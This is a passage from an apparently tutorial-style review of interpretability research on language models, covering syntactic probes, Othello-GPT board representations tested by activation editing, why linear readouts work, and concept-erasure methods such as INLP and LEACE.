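A probe could get many links right without any grammar. In "the dog ate the bone", knowing that dogs eat bones is enough to guess which words belong together. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed these clues by taking test sentences from an English corpus and replacing words with invented ones, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", that had the same part of speech and the right endings. The probes had trained on ordinary sentences. Since the correct trees didn't change, the probes' scores shouldn't have changed either if they had learned to extract grammar alone.

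The scores fell for all three models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The small parser from the earlier comparison lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average, though on BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by distance correlation. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only the most common tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

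So the probes had relied partly on meaning. It is harder to tell how much grammar the models encode, because invented words are unfamiliar to the model as well as to the probe, and a B fitted to ordinary sentences may weight semantic clues that usually help. The fair test would be to train the probes on nonsense too, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough invented words for that. They concluded only that these probes shouldn't count as evidence about syntax, and drew no conclusion about BERT itself. Their judgment of the probes seems too strong for BERT, given the 20-point lead that remained, but about right for GPT-2.

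### Newer and larger models

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and examined which links the probes miss. The distance between the linked words in the sentence matters most. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a separation of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was also lower for links deep in the tree. How predictable the words were made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring after the nonsense-word results, although even a surprising real word has a meaning, unlike an invented one.

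The probe can make elementary errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tends to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so B may have learned to favour neighbours. The model may also store the tree in a form that no linear map can recover, or may not store it faithfully. Even so, the probes did far better overall than distances between raw activations.

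An average over all links hides large differences between kinds of link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each grammatical relation separately in five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries scored near the top. Links between a main clause and an adverbial clause ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") scored near the bottom, though they are about as frequent as passive auxiliaries. The usual distance between the linked words and the variety of the relation's heads explained most of the variation. A fully abstract representation of "subject of" should not depend on whether the verbs resemble each other. But the patterns vanished in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, so they don't come merely from which words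 occur together.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) found that in 13 models, the probe's distances also vary with clause type, even when the number of links stays fixed. Nobody trained the probe on clause type.

The strongest evidence against using the probe to measure a model's grammatical ability comes from *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which Manning co-authored. The team trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models of up to eight billion parameters. They also tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical and the model should give that sentence the higher probability. Across the 32 models, no probe's accuracy significantly predicted the overall BLiMP score. On some of the hardest pairs, the team checked whether the probe had found the one link that matters,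 such as the link from subject to verb. The probe's success on that link matched the model's success in choosing the right sentence only 40–60% of the time, roughly chance level.

The models' average scores are fairly close together on both measures, which makes a correlation hard to detect. A model might also use the tree for something other than these choices. Only an intervention, such as erasing syntax from the activations, can show whether the model uses the tree.

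*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) adds the missing arrows and labels by extending the structural probe so that the angle between two words' vectors gives the direction and type of their link. The accuracy of this "polar probe" also falls more slowly than the structural probe's as the distance between words grows.

### Trees without a trained probe

All these probes learn from annotated trees. Several methods do without the training.

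Attention weights can give a parse without any new parameters. Each attention head, one of several units working in parallel within a layer, assigns every word a set of weights over the words it can draw on. Linking words by their largest weights, again with a spanning tree, produces the parse. Vigneaux and colleagues note that in most of the "syntactic" heads that Clark and colleagues identified in BERT in 2019, a dependent attends mainly to its grammatical head. But BERT-base has 144 attention heads, and finding the ones that follow grammar requires labelled sentences. A head that tracks one relation also doesn't give the whole tree, and a large weight shows where information came from but not what it was or whether it affected the output.

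Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured influence more directly. BERT learns largely by guessing hidden, or masked, words. To measure how much "dogs" affects "bark", the method masks "bark" and records the final vector at that position. It then masks "dogs" as well and records the vector at the position of "bark" again. The distance between the two vectors is the influence of "dogs" on "bark". The method repeats this for every ordered pair of words to fill a table, and a standard parsing algorithm uses the table to find the tree with the greatest total influence.

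On a corpus of ordinary English sentences, 52.1% of the links in these trees were correct, compared with 39.9% for a chain that joins each word to the next. When the links also had to point in the right direction, the scores were 41.7% and 35.0%, and a BERT with random weights scored 10.2%. All the methods were given the true root of each sentence, which raises the scores a little. Wu and colleagues concede that most of the structure they recovered is simple and local.

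However, some of the "errors" are legitimate alternatives. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the corpus has "Sunday" as the head. Linguists have used both conventions. A supervised probe learns whichever convention its labels follow, so it can't reveal which one, if any, the model itself follows. Perturbed masking can, but it misses grammatical information that doesn't affect the model's guess at a masked word. It also requires a mask token, which GPT-style models lack.

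Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, has no trained parameters but needs trees to compare against. It lists the distances between all pairs of items in each of two spaces and correlates the lists. This measures how similar the spaces are but does not produce a parse. The items can be words in a sentence, or whole sentences compared by the similarity of their trees. For the four-word example, the correlation between tree distances and raw squared distances is exactly 0, because the third coordinate obscures the tree structure in the activations. Applying B raises the correlation to 0.95. The method detects structure that dominates a representation but can easily miss structure confined to a small part of it, which is where Hewitt and Manning found the trees.

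### DirectProbe

Zhou and Srikumar (2021) argue that a probe's score depends on the kind of classifier and on chance. On one task, accuracy varied by as much as 8% between training runs of the same classifier. Their method, *DirectProbe*, uses the labels without training a classifier, by examining how the labelled points lie in space. Each point starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged region would overlap a cluster with a different label, and stops when no more merges are possible.

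If the number of clusters equals the number of labels, straight boundaries can separate the labels. For 17 parts of speech, BERT and ELMo gave exactly 17 clusters, while RoBERTa-large gave 1,487. That looks like a dramatic difference, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training points, so a few stray points can evidently break up the clusters. The gaps between clusters are more informative. BERT's layers with wider gaps tended to allow more accurate classifiers, and labels with narrow gaps accounted for nearly all the confusions. (To measure a gap, DirectProbe finds the widest margin between two clusters, which is itself a way of fitting a linear classifier. What it avoids is having to choose one type of probe in advance.)

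DirectProbe can handle grammatical relations if the researcher joins the activations of a word and its head into a single point and labels that point with their relation, such as "subject" or "object". This shows how well the space separates the types of relation. DirectProbe can't recover the tree this way, because the researcher has already supplied the linked pairs.

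## Othello: a probe result tested by editing activations

It is debatable whether a model ought to contain a grammar tree, because the tree is a linguist's analysis of a sentence. In a board game, by contrast, the rules and the moves so far determine the position exactly, and they also determine which moves would become legal if one piece changed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this in *Emergent World Representations* to ask whether a network trained only to continue lists of moves represents the board or has learned only many statistics about which moves tend to follow which.

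In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to know whose disc is there now.

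### The model and its training data

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers per activation. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, which player made a move, or how the move changed the board.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Only 0.02% of its predictions on unfamiliar games were illegal.

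### Probing the 64 squares

For each square, a separate probe predicted "empty", "black" or "white" from the activation at the latest move. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates across the eight layers, in per cent:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

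The linear probe did only a little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. A probe with a hidden layer lowered the error to 1.7% on the network trained on synthetic games. Such a probe can compute some of the board state itself, but the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so training must have put information about the board into the activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

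### Changing the board inside the model

A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. To test whether the model used the board state, Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, then checked the model's moves.

Suppose the board B has a white disc on E6, and the target board B′ is the same except that the disc is black. The model processes the game as usual up to layer 4. The probe for E6 reads the activation x at the latest move, and a loss L measures how far its answer is from "black". In ordinary training, gradient descent would change the probe's weights to reduce this loss. Here the weights stay fixed and the activation changes instead:

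x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p is the probe and α is the step size. After several such steps, the probe reports a black disc. The model then computes the next layer from the edited activation. Attention also brings in information from earlier moves, which nobody has edited, so this layer can partly undo the change. The experimenters therefore edit again after each layer up to the last, five layers in all.

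The test compares the N legal moves in B′ with the model's N most probable moves. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors against B′. With the edit, it averaged 0.12, or about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

The probe was trained to predict what was on each square, not which moves are legal. An edit that changed only the probe's output would not be expected to produce the right new moves, so the fact that the edits did produce them is good evidence that the model uses the board information.

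A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors per case fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model couldn't have got these answers by memorising games. But the boards may still be made up of familiar local patterns, so the result doesn't show that the model treats the board as a whole.

The same edits can help explain a particular prediction. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred move fell. In the model trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the one trained on championship games, as one would expect of a model that imitates players trying to win.

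### Mine and yours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes could read the board after all. Their probes used the same activations but classified each disc as "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's) instead of "black" or "white". Linear accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of a probe with a hidden layer trained on the old labels.

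Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, but a linear probe can't. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the disc on C4 is mine and −1 if it is yours. The second is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each color occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two numbers nonlinearly, which would explain why Li and colleagues' larger probe succeeded.

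With linear directions, the edit becomes a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 for the gradient method. Removing a disc altogether left 0.02. The edit has to cover enough layers to work, perhaps because later layers still have access to the original information.

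The linear directions also made it easier to see how the model computes the board. Some attention heads draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, alternating as the game goes on, which fits "mine" and "yours" better than fixed colours. A probe can read whether a square is empty with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention, since a square is occupied once its token has appeared. The model also has directions for which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting one of these directions reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so they also affect the model's predictions.

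Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplies a baseline that neither team had. A simple classifier that knows who placed each disc, but never works out any flips, already gets 80% of squares right in terms of black and white. Garg calls this the floor and measures how far a probe rises above it:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling for Othello is 1, because the moves determine the board. The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, which gives a U of −0.30, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.99, which is 92% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

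The first linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white, whereas the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so this representation lets the model use one set of rules to predict either player's moves. Nanda and colleagues give a similar example from physics. If a model computing gravity stored the square of a distance, one could call that a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. A linear probe can therefore fail because the model lacks the information, stores it nonlinearly, or stores a slightly different property linearly. Trying other labels can help to distinguish these cases, but a researcher who tries enough of them will eventually find one that fits by chance. Any label that fits therefore needs a test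 on new data and preferably an intervention.

Other models also give little reason to assume that nonlinear probes are necessary. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear probes in a model that controls robots. The linear probe was significantly better at the 95% level in 13 of 48 comparisons, and the nonlinear probe in none.

### A world model or a collection of local rules?

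Whether Othello-GPT has a world model depends partly on what the term means. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) use it for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. The version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games clearly meets that definition. A stricter definition would require the model to treat identical boards the same way, whatever moves led to them, and to compute its next move from the board.

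Nanda and colleagues found early evidence against the stronger claim. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the model's representation of the board also worked in late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to have more than one way of finding moves.

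Work on individual neurons suggests that many of these ways are local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found by Lin and colleagues in 2024, that follows a rule for one part of one row rather than a general procedure for flipping discs. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

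To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be from the answers to up to four questions about the board or the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees kept the model's accuracy high, while removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

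A finer test switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. For 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern applied, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. The tenfold difference supports the rules, but in most cases the probability fell much less, so other mechanisms must contribute. The trees also leave more than half of layer 5 unexplained.

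The model could still have a board representation despite these findings. Most of the questions in the trees are about what is on a square, and the trees worked about as well when the answers came from probes on the model's activations. The rules in layers 5 and 6 may therefore use a board representation that earlier layers have built. The findings are evidence against the idea that the model applies one compact version of Othello's rules everywhere.

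Training data also makes a large difference. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports Vafa and colleagues' finding that a model trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. If an experimenter replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games become invalid. The model trained on synthetic games does not have this problem. Li and colleagues' championship model was also the worse of their two, and even a nonlinear probe failed to read 9.4% of its squares, so it is not surprising that such a model lacks a reliable internal representation of the board.

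*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead examines how a model extrapolates after learning from a small amount of new data. Othello models tended to extrapolate according to which next moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training a model to predict moves does little to make it distinguish those boards for other purposes. The model may thus represent the board and use it without relying on it when learning something new.

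By contrast, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained models from seven families, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and argues that its results support the hypothesis more directly than the original probes did. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also says that Othello-GPT learned an internal model of the rules and the board.

The best recent evidence for an abstract board comes from Chawla and colleagues, who trained one network on Othello in two notations. The second notation shuffled which token stands for which square. Corresponding probe directions in the two notations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.03, where identical directions score 1. A single rotation of the whole space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure raised it to only 0.68 for random directions. The network had learned the same arrangement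 of directions in both notations. In networks trained on two games with different rules, adding probe directions from one game changed the network's internal board for the other nearly as well as that game's own directions did.

Cao and colleagues looked for the rules themselves in the model trained on synthetic games. Linear probes on layer 5 distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and, among illegal moves, those onto occupied squares from those that trap no discs. An unsupervised detector, which compares how much the activation changes between consecutive moves before and after the suspect move, reached an AUROC of about 0.68. These results show that the activations contain information about rule violations. Cao and colleagues left it to later work to test whether the model uses that information.

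The model trained on synthetic games therefore represents the board in the weaker sense and uses that representation, apparently through a large set of local rules. Whether to call this a "world model" is mostly a question of definition. The practical question is how well the rules cover unfamiliar positions, and the championship model shows that their coverage can be poor.

### Why linear readouts work

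Othello-GPT has nonlinear components in every layer, so it is not obvious why it should represent the board linearly. Jiang and colleagues proposed that training favours linear representations. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture requires them.

A transformer's parts communicate largely through matrix multiplication. An attention head applies a matrix to the vectors it carries from one position to another, and the unembedding matrix U turns the final activation into token scores. Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in several contexts and some weighted sum of these scores reveals it in every context:

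φᵀU h(c) = g(f(c))

Here h(c) is the activation in context c, f(c) is the feature's value there, φ is the list of weights, and g turns the value into a number. If w = Uᵀφ, the left side is w·h(c). Two contexts with the same feature value therefore have the same projection onto w, so their activations can differ only at right angles to it. Whatever this readout detects about the feature lies along w in every context. A feature that needs several readouts occupies a subspace with several dimensions.

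The proof is correct but establishes less than the claim about architecture suggests, because the definition of a communicable feature already requires it to be linearly readable. The proof explains why a linear readout that works in every context must find the feature in the same place, but not why a model makes a particular feature linearly readable. For example, Othello-GPT's activations contain a disc's absolute colour, but a linear readout cannot extract it.

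A second argument partly fills the gap. Large language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions, so they can't give each token a direction at right angles to all the others. A model can save space by having related tokens share directions, such as one for "country", which is a reason to expect the output layer to read those shared features linearly. This argument assumes that each context involves only a few features, so that they seldom interfere. It doesn't cover Othello-GPT, which has only 60 tokens and 512 dimensions.

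Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where the numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12. They replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but in some runs a linear probe reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output layer evidently allows representations that linear probes can't decode. This supports the architectural explanation, though the evidence comes from one small task.

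If features have fixed directions, a word's vector should help locate the concept it names. In Llama 3 8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the vector for a class name such as "France" with vectors for indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four tasks, the name's vector was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads.

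### Features that need more than one direction

The circles in modular arithmetic are a feature that no single direction can represent. For example, on a clock face with 12 at (0, 1), 3 at (1, 0), 6 at (0, −1) and 9 at (−1, 0), the second coordinate alone can't distinguish 3 from 9, and the first can't distinguish 12 from 6. Any other single direction will also give some nearby or opposite times almost the same score.

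A linear probe can still read the hour if it has a separate direction for each hour. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 o'clock a score of 1 and 2 and 4 o'clock a score of 0.87, so 3 o'clock scores highest. This is why a linear probe could succeed on the circular runs. All twelve directions lie in the same plane, so a circle is also compatible with Saurez and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a subspace rather than a single direction.

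Adding a fixed vector worked for editing Othello discs, but it would fail here, even though a linear probe reads the hours perfectly. Moving from 12 to 3 means adding (1, −1). Adding the same vector to 3 gives (2, −1), which is off the circle, while 6 is at (0, −1). Adding three hours from any starting point requires rotating the activation by a quarter turn.

Linear probes for the Othello board use 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. A list of these directions doesn't show that "C4 is mine" and "C4 is yours" concern the same square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe with one vector for each square, one for each colour, and a matrix that combines a square with a colour. They could recover the ordinary linear probes directly from these parameters, and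 the geometry of the probe's weights matched the layout of the board. They suggest that the directions linear probes find may be projections of more structured representations.

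## Erasing grammatical information to test whether the model uses it

The Othello edits made a good test because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal on the edited board. Grammar seldom gives such a definite answer. If a researcher changes "noun" to "verb" inside an activation, nobody can say exactly which word the model should predict next. A cruder test is to delete the grammatical information and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

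Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed why such a test is necessary. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Yet when they froze the networks and probed them for tense, one network design scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. The results were similar when they probed for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Memorised words can't explain these results, because the probe was tested on different verbs and nouns from those it was trained on.

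Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In networks trained on the full set of pairs, starting from random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. But the team also found properties that were useless for the task in networks that had learned their word vectors from scratch, and even found properties that had been scattered through artificial data as random noise.

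### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) treat the model as two parts, one that computes an activation and one that turns it into a prediction. They erase a property from the activation, pass the result to the second part, and measure how much accuracy falls.

To erase the property they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out* to remove attributes such as gender. It has three steps:

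1. Train a linear probe for the property. Call its weights w.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations. If it still does better than always guessing the commonest label, repeat step 2 with the new weights.

If w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), then w·h = 3 and w·w = 1, so h′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Applying the same projection to all activations sets their first coordinate to 0, so the probe gives them all the same score.

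One round of projection is rarely enough to erase a property. Suppose that plural nouns have an average activation of (3, 4) and singular nouns one of (1, 3). After the projection the averages are (0, 4) and (0, 3), so a second probe can still use the second coordinate. Removing that as well leaves (0, 0) for every word, which erases all other information along with the property. BERT has 768 dimensions rather than two, so removing one direction takes away a much smaller share of the space. But for a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label, so several rounds can remove many dimensions.

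Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from BERT's last layer. BERT's input was the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
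|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property harmed the model (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). The probe found the starts of phrases 26 points more accurately than guessing would, but erasing that information did no harm. The type of grammatical link had the lowest probe accuracy of the six properties, but removing it did the most damage.

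Six properties are too few for the correlation to mean much. A more serious problem is that the properties rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions removed. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves hardly any of the activation, whatever those directions encoded. The random control helps with the middle rows, since removing 264 random directions causes a 4-point drop, while removing the 264 for coarse parts of speech causes a 32-point drop. It doesn't help with the first row. Elazar and colleagues warned against using these figures to rank the properties by importance.

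The phrase boundaries are better evidence because erasing them removed so few directions. Even so, the result suggests only that the boundaries are unused at the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had used them in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted and erased the boundaries from one layer at a time, accuracy fell slightly, with the largest drop for the middle layers.

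The model's mistakes are also what one would expect if it had lost information about parts of speech rather than suffered general damage. With the word hidden and coarse parts of speech erased, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one case, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards.

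### Erasing in one step

INLP needed a second round in the toy example because the probe's weights pointed in a different direction from the difference between the two averages, which is (2, 1). Mean projection removes the component along (2, 1) instead. This moves both averages, (3, 4) and (1, 3), to (−1, 2) in one projection and leaves a dimension intact. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one such projection made gender about as hard for linear probes to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the space less.

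Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that some linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation exactly when the classes' average activations differ. A linear probe's average score over a class's activations equals its score for their average, so if all classes share the same average activation, they get the same average score. For any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, variation around that average score cannot reduce the expected loss.

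Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts this correlated part from the activation. With 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

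The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it doesn't apply to accuracy or AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples after the two classes' average scores are equal. Suppose four positive examples score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and every negative example scores 0. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the six BERT experiments. These are the word accuracies, in per cent, again from a starting point of 94%:

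| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results don't show whether the model uses those properties. INLP also depends on random starting weights, and for fine parts of speech it removed many more directions here than in the original study. With LEACE, removing any of the three properties still hurt the model, but the damage from removing the type of grammatical link fell from more than 85 points to about 7, so most of the original damage came from the removal method.

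A weaker form of the claim that probe accuracy doesn't predict importance still holds. Probes identified coarse parts of speech most accurately, but erasing that information hurt the model's performance least. This comparison now covers only three properties, because the team could not get the data for the other three.

As a second check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the erased property by attaching the correct label to each erased activation and retraining the output layer. Accuracy after LEACE then rose above 96% for all three properties. After INLP it reached only 87% for grammatical links, so INLP must have removed other information as well.

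Even so, random directions are a fairly weak control. In the version of the experiment with hidden words, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the originals after LEACE erased fine-grained part-of-speech information, and 0.97 after random removal. Targeted erasure therefore changes the activations more, and some of its effect may come from the size of the change. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to grammar but along which the activations vary just as much.

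### What erasure destroys and what it leaves

Even the smallest edit that hides a property can damage information about correlated properties. Subjects tend to come early in English sentences, so a probe for "subject" can use word position, and erasing its direction may erase some information about position. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) constructed the most favourable conditions they could for a probe to learn only the intended concept, but the trained probe still gave weight to other features. LEACE has the same problem because it removes whatever correlates linearly with the labels.

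Erasure can also remove too little. In the toy version of Othello, each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square. If all four corners are equally common, both colours have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and the model's nonlinear layers might still recover the colour. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can stop every nonlinear function from recovering the erased information without badly damaging the activation, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. Erasers designed for one kind of nonlinear probe have not generalised well to other kinds.

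When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had apparently worked the property out again, perhaps from the identity of the words, or had made a remaining nonlinear trace linear. So if erasing a property from an early layer does little damage, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't need it. Erasure from later layers was harder to undo, and it hurt predictions most at layer 11 of 12. Belrose and colleagues found the same peak with LEACE. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech in the early layers, but they measured where a probe could extract them rather than where the model used them.

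Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer to stop later layers from recovering the erased property, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers one layer at a time, because each erasure changes the activations that the next layer produces. Erasing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA 30B's average loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.62. This shows that the model depends on something that correlates linearly with parts of speech.

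How much the model depends on part-of-speech information is less clear. An older eraser, which also makes the averages equal but ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.16. In Pythia 12B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, although a predictor that uses only token frequencies would get 2.66. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make a model do worse than that, so part of the increase probably comes from giving the layers activations unlike any in training.

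### How reliable the interventions are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure on one simple task. In "the boy with the keys … the door", BERT has to choose "locks" over "lock" because the verb agrees with "boy", not "keys". The team altered the subject's grammatical number in the activation, then checked the result with validation probes they had trained on separate data in which the numbers of the two nouns were independent.

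Completeness measures whether the edit reached its target. For a switch from singular to plural, it is the probability p that the validation probe gives to "plural". For an erasure the probe should be undecided, so completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is only 0.2. The second measure is how little the edit changes the probe's verdict on the other noun. (Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, which is not Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method can't score well by doing nothing. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

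| Method | What it does | Completeness | Other noun preserved | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of each classifier's boundary, whereas INLP leaves it on the boundary. Under this intervention, BERT went from choosing the correct verb form 98.6% of the time to choosing the wrong one nearly every time.

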